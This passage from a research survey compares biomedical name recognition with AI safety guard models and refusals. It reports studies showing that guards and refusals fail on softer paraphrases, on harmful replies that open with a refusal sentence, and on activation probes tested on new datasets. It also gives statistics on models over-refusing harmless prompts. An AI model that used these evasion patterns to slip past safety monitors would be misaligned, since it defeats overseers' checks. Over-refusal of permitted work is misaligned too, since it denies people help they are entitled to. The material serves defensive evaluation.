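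The second cause is that BioBERT relied on statistics about ordinary words in its training set. Kim and Kang read 100 of its errors on new names and new concepts in BC5CDR and attributed 36 to these statistics. For example, "epithelial" never formed part of a disease name in the training set, and BioBERT failed to mark "epithelial defects" in the test set, which the annotators had labelled as a disease because of its meaning. The count depends on the researchers' own reading of the errors and does not explain the other 64.

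Their remedy is to make word statistics less useful during training. For each word and each possible label, they calculate b, the share of the word's occurrences in the training set that have this label. They multiply it by the model's own probability p and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

combined probability = p × b / (sum of p × b over all labels)

Suppose 90 per cent of a word's occurrences are in disease names, and the model gives p = 0.5 for both "disease" and "other". The combined probability of "disease" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. If this occurrence is in a disease name, the error is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 without the adjustment, so training changes the model little. If it is not, the error is 0.9, and training pushes the model to use the context to tell the difference. After training, the system drops b and uses p alone.

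The gains were small. On BC5CDR, recall rose from 74.9 to 77.1 per cent for new names and from 73.7 to 74.7 per cent for new concepts, while recall on seen names fell by about a point and precision by two. Recall rose more for some unusual names, such as "precocious puberty", where it went from 71.1 to 90.0 per cent. For "COVID-19", the gain was only 1.6 points on the system trained on the NCBI corpus, compared with 10.9 points from adding ten invented names of the right shape. The adjusted system also wrongly marked some fragments, such as "Loss of", as names. Discouraging a shortcut does not teach a system what to use instead. A few examples of the missing kind can help more, provided that someone knows what kind is missing.

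### How benchmarks hide the gap

BioBERT's overall recall on BC5CDR is 86.3 per cent, but 62 per cent of the names in the test set also occur in the training set, so this figure mostly measures how well the system recognises familiar names. On a test set containing only the other 38 per cent, recall would be about 74 per cent.

The same problem affects entity normalization. Tutubalina, Kadurin and Miftahutdinov (2020), in *Fair Evaluation in Concept Normalization*, found that about 80 per cent of the names in common test sets repeated names in the training data or elsewhere in the same test set. They removed the repeats and retested BioSyn, then one of the best systems. BioSyn adds all training names to its dictionary, so it can look them up.

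| Names tested | Accuracy on the official test set | Accuracy without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases, NCBI corpus | 90.7% | 72.5% |
| Diseases, BC5CDR | 93.5% | 74.1% |
| Chemicals, BC5CDR | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Genes | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Side effects in drug labels | 95.6% | 83.2% |
| Side effects in tweets | 83.8% | 60.5% |
| Average | 91.8% | 76.7% |

The cleaned test sets mix new names for known concepts with new concepts. In the tweets, 165 of the 201 remaining concepts also occurred in the training data, so most of the difficulty there must come from people describing known side effects in phrases that were not in the training data.

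The official score may better predict performance on an archive that resembles the training data, because real texts also repeat common names. The cleaned score, with repeats removed, is more informative about rare names, because few of them have appeared in training.

Overlap is only one reason a benchmark can overstate a system's ability. Ferré and Langlais (2023), in *An analysis of entity normalization evaluation biases in specialized domains*, ran BioSyn on the NCBI corpus and on a corpus about the habitats of bacteria. Accuracy was 30.5 points lower on the habitat corpus. That corpus repeats fewer training examples in its test set (25 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in the NCBI corpus), and about half of its test concepts are absent from training, compared with a quarter in the NCBI corpus. But almost one in five of its names is also ambiguous, so unfamiliar names cannot account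 for the whole difference.

Ferré and Langlais also examined choices that researchers often leave out of their papers:

- Shorter lists of answers: some evaluations let a system choose only among concepts that occur in the annotated data. On the NCBI corpus, this cut the options from 9,664 to 751 and raised the accuracy of another system, C-Norm, by 12.5 points. BioSyn gained only 1.2.
- Scoring rules: when a name has several correct codes, BioSyn's own scoring program gives full marks for finding one of them. On the habitat corpus, this raised BioSyn's accuracy by 6.5 points to 65.6 per cent. That is just above the 64.8 per cent that C-Norm scored under the stricter rule, so a careless comparison would have reversed the ranking.
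- Preparation of the text: BioSyn corrects spelling and expands abbreviations before it looks for a match. All these steps together added 8.3 points on the NCBI corpus but 2.5 on the habitat corpus.

A more direct check is to test finished systems on texts from other sources, as Fomin did for probes by leaving out whole datasets. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition and normalization tools* (2024) tested five medical systems on corpora that none of them had trained on. It reports F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The best system, HunFlair2, reached an average F1 of 60 per cent.

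For diseases, the BERN2 system had a published accuracy of 93.9 per cent on BC5CDR and an F1 of 48.5 per cent on MedMentions. Much of this drop comes from a harder task, because BERN2 was given the names in the published test and only had to choose codes, while on MedMentions it also had to find the names. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as a rough indication of the size of the drop. New texts can also be easier. PubTator, another of the five systems, did better on genes in a new corpus than in its own (86.0 compared with 72.7 per cent), because nearly all the genes in the new corpus were human, which reduced confusion between species.

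Some errors came from disagreements about codes. BERN2 and a system called bent gave "mouse" the codes for an unspecified mouse and for the mouse genus, but the annotators had used the code for the house mouse. The house mouse accounts for half of all species mentions in the corpus, so both systems scored below 15 per cent on species.

*What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, May 2026) proposes that researchers measure such properties before they use a corpus as a test. It compares nine corpora, and one of its measures is the overlap between training and test sets, which is the number of distinct items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This figure can be low even when many test names are familiar. If a training set has 1,000 distinct names, a test set has 300, and 150 occur in both, the overlap is 150 / 1,150, or 13 per cent,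 although the system has seen half of the test names in training.

In CellLink, a corpus of cell types, the overlap between the training and test sets is 9.1 per cent for names, 27.9 per cent for the words inside them and 40.6 per cent for concepts. Many of the new names are new combinations of familiar words, such as "resting CD4 memory T cells". Doing well on these shows that a system can handle new combinations, but not that it can handle an entirely new name like "COVID-19". The NCBI corpus is a harder test of new concepts, because the overlap of concepts is only 19.6 per cent.

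Leaman and colleagues also found that the average number of surface forms per concept ranges from 1.48 in BioID, a corpus of figure captions, to 3.74 in CellLink. A test with two or three forms per concept covers very little of the long tail, and these counts include only forms that occur in the corpus, not the unrecorded synonyms that Blair and colleagues tried to estimate. In addition, more than 90 per cent of the abstracts in the NCBI corpus date from before 2000, so a system can score well on it without recognising disease names introduced in the last 25 years.

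### Where things stand in 2026

The BioBERT and BioSyn scores are out of date. Both systems use a small language model from before 2020, while newer systems use much larger ones trained on far more text. Researchers also use language models to write or label training examples for concepts that human annotators never covered.

In *SynCABEL*, Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, to write three example sentences for each concept. They gave the model the concept's definitions and known synonyms, and prompted it to generate ways of mentioning the concept before writing the sentences. They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, to link names to concepts, using these sentences mixed with human-labelled text. Average Recall@1, the share of names for which the system's first answer is correct, rose from 72.3 to 75.3 per cent across four test sets.

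The gain came mainly from concepts that were missing from the human-labelled training data:

| Test set | Known concepts, without and with synthetic examples | Unseen concepts, without and with synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| MedMentions (English abstracts) | 81.8% → 82.2% | 46.0% → 49.0% |
| QUAERO (French article titles) | 90.5% → 89.7% | 58.7% → 65.1% |
| QUAERO (French drug documents) | 89.0% → 92.0% | 52.5% → 62.4% |
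| SPACCC (Spanish case reports) | 83.0% → 83.0% | 20.8% → 30.2% |

Even with the synthetic examples, the system did much worse on unseen concepts. In the Spanish reports, it got 30 per cent of them right, compared with 83 per cent of the known ones. For the English and French sets, the researchers wrote examples only for concepts with a definition, so some unseen concepts had no examples. Wider coverage might have brought larger gains.

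Remaki and colleagues divided their results by concept, not by name. The 83 per cent for known concepts therefore combines names the system had seen with new names for the same concepts, so it can't be used to tell whether the system got better at recognising new synonyms. Adding synthetic sentences left that figure unchanged in the Spanish reports, so there is no sign of a large improvement there.

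The scores are somewhat too low, because a system is marked wrong if it chooses a suitable concept with a different code from the one the annotators chose. Counting the mismatches that GPT-5.2 judged acceptable raised the share of acceptable answers in the Spanish reports from 67.0 to 72.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 agreed with a clinician on only about two thirds of a sample of 150 mismatches, but when they disagreed, it was more often too strict than too lenient.

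Human labels cover very few concepts. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) used two large catalogues, one of physical abnormalities and one of processes that upset the body's balance. The hand-labelled corpora covered 2.35 per cent of the concepts in each. Labels from language models raised coverage to 69 per cent for the first catalogue and 54 per cent for the second.

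These labels were poor, with an F1 of 27.6 per cent against human labels on the catalogue of processes. A system trained on them reached an F1 of at most 18.5 per cent, while one trained on human labels reached 78.6. But the system trained on machine labels made closer predictions for concepts missing from its training data. The researchers measured closeness by arranging all concepts in a tree and giving each an address. If the right address is 4-2-7-1 and the closest prediction is 4-2-5-3, the first two of four steps match, so the score is 50 per cent. With the largest training sets and the same type of tree, the average score was 41.4 per cent for machine labels and 30.5 for human ones. The comparison is not exact, because the two systems had different test passages. The labels came from Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old by 2026, and stronger models would probably make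 fewer mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also asked for concepts that a text expresses without naming. In one abstract, annotators linked a phrase about melanin synthesis in the hair, skin and eyes to "generalized hypopigmentation", a lack of colour. They could infer this link only from the rest of the abstract, so no list of names would supply it.

Abbreviations remain difficult too. Columbia University's *Beyond the Guesswork* (2026) describes MCM, an agent that uses a language model to interpret a name and then a conventional matching program to find its UMLS entry. The language model decides whether the name needs clarification, expands it using the surrounding text and checks that the expansion keeps the meaning. "CJS" can stand for Curry-Jones syndrome, Culler-Jones syndrome or Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and MCM correctly chose the first from the context.

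MCM's first answer was right for 36.3 per cent of the abbreviations in MedMentions that the training data lacked, compared with 11.5 per cent for KrissBERT, an established system. MCM's first answer was still wrong for nearly two thirds of them.

### How far the comparison with safety goes

Medical researchers can separate new names from new concepts because they have codes for the concepts. Even these codes leave room for disagreement, as the "mouse" example shows, but there are no comparable codes for harm. Each developer defines its own categories, and the boundaries are unclear, partly because intent matters. If a guard model misses a prompt, it may be unclear whether the prompt was a new wording of a known harm, a new kind of harm, or a harmless request that somebody labelled too strictly. A detailed written policy, such as the one behind HaloGuard, could serve the same purpose as the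 codes, but only for developers who accept it.

Doctors and scientists want readers to understand them, so they build new names from familiar parts and often give the full name next to an abbreviation. Someone who wants to hide a harmful request can choose wording that a detector is likely to miss, and can try again after a failure. Suppose a detector catches 75 per cent of new wordings, roughly BioBERT's recall on new disease names. If four attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent. A writer who learns from each failure could do better. However, the chatbot must still understand the request in order to help, which limits how much the writer can disguise it.

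Safety detectors have an easier task in one respect, because they only need to give a yes-or-no answer. A system that confuses Curry-Jones syndrome with Culler-Jones syndrome has failed at normalisation, but it has correctly recognised a disease. A guard model that mistakes a question about one poison for a question about another can still block it. Some of the near misses that Liu and colleagues measured would count as successes under a yes-or-no standard. The low scores for MCM and for unseen concepts in SynCABEL are therefore weak evidence of how often a safety detector would fail.

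Kim and Kang's experiment is the closest match, since their systems only had to recognise that something was a disease. Recall still fell by 18 points on new names. Wrong boundaries explain part of that loss, but not the failures on "COVID-19". A guard model has an advantage because it judges a whole request, which may contain several clues besides the unfamiliar name. Kim and Kang could report only recall for the three groups, because a wrongly marked phrase belongs to none of them, so their results don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise if it were adjusted to find more of the unfamiliar names.

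## Do guard models and refusals change when only the wording changes?

A guard model that captures the concept of harm should give the same verdict when a text is paraphrased in ordinary English. Researchers test this by wording the same content in several ways and comparing the verdicts.

### Why an average can hide the gap

Suppose the fever detector, with its threshold of 0.60, scores five ways of asking the same question:

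| Wording | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I lower a fever?" | 0.95 | Yes |
| "What's the best way to reduce a fever?" | 0.92 | Yes |
| "What brings a high temperature down?" | 0.88 | Yes |
| "His temperature won't come down. What can I do?" | 0.81 | Yes |
| "She's burning up. How do I cool her off?" | 0.34 | No |

The average score is 0.78, well above the threshold. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions includes 100 about fever, spread evenly over these five wordings. If the detector raises no false alarms, its accuracy is 98 per cent, even though it misses all 20 questions that use the fifth wording.

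Recall doesn't show how a detector's misses are distributed. Suppose a test covers 20 different requests in five wordings each, and a detector misses 20 of the 100 texts. Its recall is 80 per cent whether it missed every wording of four requests or one wording of each of the 20. But in the second case, anyone willing to rephrase can get any of the 20 requests past the detector. To tell these cases apart, testers have to group the texts by meaning and count the groups in which the verdict changes.

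### How often verdicts flip

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, grouped texts this way to test how guard models judge a chatbot's replies. They used Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, to answer prompts from a public dataset on hate speech, paraphrase each answer, and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Six open guard models then scored every version from 0 to 1, with the verdict changing at 0.5. Unlike the fever detector's scores, high scores here mean safe.

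The flip rate is the share of original replies with at least one paraphrase that gets the opposite verdict. The table groups the replies by the original's score. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Guard | Original rated unsafe (0–0.25) | In between | Original rated safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
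| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Guard models almost always gave a safe rating to paraphrases of replies they had rated safe. But when a guard confidently rated a reply unsafe, it rated at least one paraphrase safe in 36 to 75 per cent of cases.

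These rates should be read with caution, because values such as 50, 60 and 75 per cent suggest that few replies fell into the unsafe group. The flip rate also rises with the number of paraphrases, because a set counts as flipped if even one paraphrase changes the verdict. If each paraphrase had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, about 65 per cent of sets of ten would count as flipped.

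Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand and attached them to many different prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average score of 0.98, but on at least one prompt this refusal's score differed from the original refusal's by 0.96, almost the full length of the scale.

### Training on agreement between paraphrases

The same paraphrase sets can serve as training material. The guard scores all n paraphrases of a reply, a program computes a common target t from those scores, and training then adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance from the target:

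loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + ... + |pₙ − t|) / n

This training needs no human labels, so the result depends entirely on the choice of the target score t. Setting t to the mean, the obvious choice, can make a guard less safe. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful reply score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, and the guard blocks the three lowest. The mean is 0.51, so using it as the target would train the guard to let all five through.

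In the experiments, training on the mean similarly raised scores, and some guards no longer rated anything as confidently unsafe. Flip rates were very low, but a guard that labels everything safe would also have a flip rate of zero. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a test set with human labels, fell by 0.7 per cent for the larger guards and 1.3 per cent for the smaller ones. Training on the median worked about as badly.

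Pinneri and Louizos therefore use a "skew-aware" target, which depends on whether the unusual scores are high or low. They convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. They then compare the quartiles, the values a quarter (Q₁), half (Q₂) and three quarters (Q₃) of the way up the ranked list:

skew = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

In the example, the quartiles are the log-odds of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95, and the skew is 0.75. A clearly positive skew means that a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, so the target is the lower quartile, here 0.20. Training then teaches the guard to block all five paraphrases. If the skew is clearly negative, the target is the upper quartile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is slightly below the middle.

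The method assumes the guard is right about most wordings. If five wordings of a harmful reply score 0.02, 0.05, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the target is 0.80, so training turns the two correct verdicts (0.02 and 0.05) into wrong ones.

On average over the six guards, the flip rate fell by 58 per cent. This figure gives equal weight to the three score groups, so it depends heavily on the unsafe group, which appears to be small. Average accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 2.5 per cent in relative terms, or about 1.6 percentage points (for Llama Guard 3 8B, it rose from 72.5 to 74.5 per cent). ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate fell the most, by 81 per cent, but its accuracy afterwards was only 49 per cent on a test with two possible answers.

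Calibration, or how closely a guard's confidence matches its accuracy, improved for four of the six guards. The average gap between the two fell from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama Guard 3 1B but grew for both Granite models, from 0.05 to 0.09 for one and from 0.09 to 0.13 for the other.

To test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar styles, Pinneri and Louizos had replies rewritten as Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. The flip rate for replies that the guards rated unsafe fell for all six guards, for example from 58 to 37 per cent for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 85 to 27 per cent for the 1B version. For replies rated safe, it rose for three guards, in one case from 19 to 27 per cent. So the training reduces missed harm in new styles, but some guards raise more false alarms after it, and none became reliable.

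### Harmful requests in softer words

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested refusals and guard models on the same harmful requests. A language model phrased each of 647 requests from public test sets at three levels of directness, without changing what they asked for. Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma 4 31B, an open chat model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations.

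| | Indirect | Plain | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 answers | 53% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 flags | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard flags | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard flags | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard flags | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Softer wording weakens both refusals and guard models, so guards help least when the model fails to refuse. Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. The best guard missed 153 of these softer versions, and the worst missed 321.

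Much of Llama Guard 3's problem is that it scores harmful requests above harmless ones less reliably when the wording is indirect. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 on blunt requests to 0.70 on indirect ones. WildGuard still ranked indirect requests well, with an AUROC of 0.96. Lowering WildGuard's threshold cut its misses among the 344 requests from 177 to 39, but it then flagged 10 per cent of harmless prompts, which few operators could accept.

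Karne also tested whether directness affects the verdict. Karne measured the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of the same request, then added that change to the activations for other indirect requests, leaving their text alone. Among requests that Gemma had answered, the share flagged rose from 26 to 100 per cent. A change computed from harmless requests alone raised it to 96 per cent. At least in this guard, blunt phrasing counts as evidence of harm, even though harmless requests can also be blunt.

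Training on labelled versions of the same request helped, but only when it included harmless requests. After training on harmful requests at all three levels, Qwen3Guard caught 98 per cent of a held-out set of indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 24 per cent. It also flagged 16 per cent of harmless requests in indirect wording, apparently because every training example in that style was labelled "unsafe". Adding harmless requests at all three levels reduced this to 1.1 per cent, and the guard still caught 89 per cent of the held-out harmful requests. However, false alarms on XSTest's harmless questions with trigger words rose from 0.4 to 9.4 per cent.

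Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found much smaller effects. They studied guards that check each of an AI agent's actions before it is carried out. They reworded the user's instruction in six English styles, including one with typing errors and one written by a person, and left the 1,220 actions unchanged. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces in the instruction, and even this altered 12.7 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts. With each guard's placebo rate subtracted, rewording changed at most 1.4 per cent of verdicts for any general-purpose model, and 3.5 per cent for the most sensitive purpose-built guard.

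This is good evidence that ordinary rewording of an instruction rarely matters if the guard can also see the action. It is weaker evidence about whether guards recognise a reworded harmful request, because the most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the instruction. The placebo matters for the other studies too, because some of the flips that Pinneri and Louizos count may come from changes as trivial as spacing.

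### Harmless requests refused in one wording

Refusals can also be inconsistent on harmless requests. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built the ParaGuard dataset from 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They generated five rewordings of each, and about 10,000 prompts passed their filters. Because all the prompts are meant to be harmless, the results can show over-refusal but not missed harm.

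They use the term "semantic confusion" for a model that refuses one prompt and accepts another with the same intent. To measure it, they compare each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted:

confusion score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the average difference between the numerical representations of matching tokens. Probability shift is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. Perplexity contrast measures how much more predictable one prompt is to the model than the other. The Confusion Index is the average score over the five pairs, and the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

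| Model | Prompts refused | Average Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, but their Confusion Rates were 41 per cent for Mistral and 0.4 per cent for Qwen. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the refusal rate alone does not measure how erratic a model's refusals are.

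The conclusion is plausible, but the measure supports it only weakly. The average index varies little between models, and the cut-off of 0.75 lies just above the highest averages in the table, so small differences in the index become large differences in the rate. The index also rises as a refused prompt and its accepted neighbours become less alike in the model's processing. A high value could therefore mean that the model accepted nothing very similar, which would be little evidence of inconsistency. The neighbours can also be rewordings of a different prompt. A more direct measure would count the original prompts for which the model accepted some rewordings and refused others.

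Another weakness is that the refusal labels rely on phrases such as "can't" and "sorry". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared phrase matching with verdicts based on the whole reply. Matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 per cent, compared with 20.9 per cent from the whole-reply verdicts, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone, matching gave 7.0 per cent instead of 11.5. If the style of a reply varies with the wording of the prompt, these labelling errors can look like inconsistent refusals.

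Most of ParaGuard's models are also old. The newer models in the same comparison consistently refused at most 2.8 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, but they still refused between 15 and 45 per cent of those in FalseReject, a harder set of harmless prompts, just as consistently. Some over-refusal comes from separate classifiers. On OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set, a classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent.

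### Harmful replies that sound like refusals

Wording typical of safe examples can make harmful text look harmless, the opposite of a trigger word's effect. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guards on chatbot replies. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat any reply containing a refusal as safe, even though a reply can decline a request and then fulfil it anyway, a recurring pattern in GPT-5 mini's replies.

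To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added one sentence to the start of 282 harmful replies and changed nothing else. They tried three sentences that decline the request and, as a control, three that don't, including a fact about Paris. In the table, a reply is lost if the guard caught the original but missed it after at least one of the three insertions. All figures are shares of the 282 replies.

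| Guard | Caught in original form | Lost with a refusal | Lost with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
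| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught only 30 per cent of the harmful replies, whichever refusal the researchers added. The added sentence had a larger effect when it was a more complete refusal, and the fragment "fulfill your request" had no effect, so the guard was not reacting to single words.

WildGuard and the GuardReasoner models were trained on the two datasets in the audit. The Nemotron guards, which hardly reacted to refusals as such, were trained on data in which safe replies also explain risks or offer other help. This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, but the guards differ in other ways. Size also seems to matter, because the smaller version lost more replies in all three families with two sizes.

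Feng and colleagues then searched seven of the guards for the internal components most responsible for the shortcut and switched them off, between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of all components. The average share of lost replies fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, and the guards caught slightly more of the unmodified harmful replies than before. The search used only refusals at the start of a reply, but the fix also worked for refusals in the middle and at the end. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, report a similar difference between newer guards. Refusal-like wording made Llama Guard 4 miss 8.3 per cent of the harmful replies it had caught, but had no effect beyond random variation on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

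### Did the paraphrases keep their meaning?

If a paraphrase changes the meaning, a changed verdict may be correct. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model to write the paraphrases and to judge whether each one kept its meaning. They tested this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted were equivalent according to those ratings.

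That figure probably understates how well the judge worked in use, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, while most sentences from a paraphrasing model should be. The judge accepted 57 per cent of the equivalent pairs and 10 per cent of the others. If four out of five candidate paraphrases keep the original meaning, about 96 per cent of those the judge accepts will keep it. But one bad paraphrase is enough to produce a flip, and at that rate 36 per cent of sets of ten accepted paraphrases would contain at least one. Raising the judge's confidence threshold reduces the risk but discards most of the good paraphrases.

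Some of the published paraphrases change the meaning. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 8B's score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people to enter, so a different score is defensible. The true flip rates are probably lower than the published ones, but finding out by how much would require checking the paraphrases by hand.

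ParaGuard's check is looser. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and a rewording passes if its similarity to the original is at least 0.60, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. This mainly measures whether two texts are about similar things, so "How do I fake a fever?" might well pass as a rewording of "How do I lower a fever?" Anonto and colleagues also selected prompts with middling risk scores, where a small change of meaning is most likely to matter, and they report no human check.

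Karne's check is much stronger. Two language models had to confirm that an answer to either version would satisfy the other. Two people read 100 sets of three versions, and one found the request unchanged in 97 sets and the other in all 100. Karne also compared Gemma's answers to the softened requests with the original requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, 86 per cent got an answer that two automatic graders both judged harmful by the original standard. A few requests whose meaning changed can't explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 per cent of the blunt versions and only 15 per cent of the indirect ones. But the result may not apply to every kind of request, because Karne dropped 67 of the original 714, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to process.

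Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the harmful text intact, but their method can only test added sentences. For real paraphrases, someone has to judge the meaning, and automatic judges can also be sensitive to wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that equivalent instructions to the same safety judge produced different rates of "harmful" verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording the safety policy changed the pass or fail verdict on 2.9 to 7.4 per cent of items, depending on the judge. The judges changed their verdicts on largely different items, so requiring two models to agree, as Karne did, should catch some errors that a single judge would miss.

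## Do activation probes respond to meaning or to wording?

An activation probe could be less sensitive to wording than a guard model, because the host model has already interpreted the text. A chatbot that gives the same advice for "She's burning up" as for "She has a fever" must at some point process the two sentences similarly. If their activations are similar at the layer the probe uses, a probe trained only on "fever" will flag both. A few hundred labelled examples could then cover many of the rarer phrasings.

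Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Linear Probes* that language models often encode high-level concepts in their activations. According to the "linear representation hypothesis", many of these concepts each correspond to a single direction. If "harmful request" is one of them, the probe's weights w only have to point along that direction to detect it.

But training can produce any of the many directions that separate the labelled examples. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. With that many activations and only 800 training prompts, a flat boundary can separate the prompts under practically any labelling, even a random one. So a perfect score on the training prompts is no evidence that w points along "harmful request".

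### Familiar and unfamiliar harmful requests

Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one public set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, with at most 500 from each. On held-out prompts from the same two sets, the probes were more than 98 per cent accurate.

They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new test sets were HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The table shows the share of prompts the probes flagged for three of the models.

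| Model | Harmful training set | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
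| Qwen 2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

Across all seven models, recall on the new harmful sets ranged from 0 to 43 per cent. In 14 of the 28 comparisons, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of the harmless Dolly prompts, which is worse than flagging prompts at random.

A developer who used these probes at their original thresholds would get these results, so as a warning about deployment they are clear. They are weaker evidence about what the probes learnt, because each figure describes a single threshold. Every flagged harmful prompt outranks every unflagged harmless one, and every flagged harmless prompt outranks every unflagged harmful one. The remaining pairs could go either way, so AUROC can lie anywhere between these limits:

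lowest = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

highest = 1 − false positive rate × (1 − recall)

For Llama 3.1 8B trained on BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench and Dolly, the limits are 0.417 × 0.86 = 0.36 and 1 − 0.14 × 0.583 = 0.92. For the worst result, Gemma 3 27B's recall of zero on HarmBench, the limits are 0 and 0.90. So the probes may have ranked the new prompts poorly, or they may have ranked them fairly well with the threshold in the wrong place.

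Other experiments show that a probe with low recall can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well. Fomin's probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on every dataset in the pool except HarmBench, caught only 43 per cent of the HarmBench prompts at its default threshold. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained a similar probe for the same model and measured an AUROC of 0.81 for separating HarmBench prompts from a pool of harmless ones. Both probes had much broader training data than Wang and colleagues', so they may also have ranked prompts better.

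### Harmless requests in a harmful pattern

To find out what their probes had learnt, Wang and colleagues first compared them with naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It calculates how much more common each one is in the harmful training prompts than in the harmless ones, and combines these ratios to classify a prompt. On held-back prompts from the datasets it was trained on, its accuracy was between 84 and 100 per cent, and mostly above 95.

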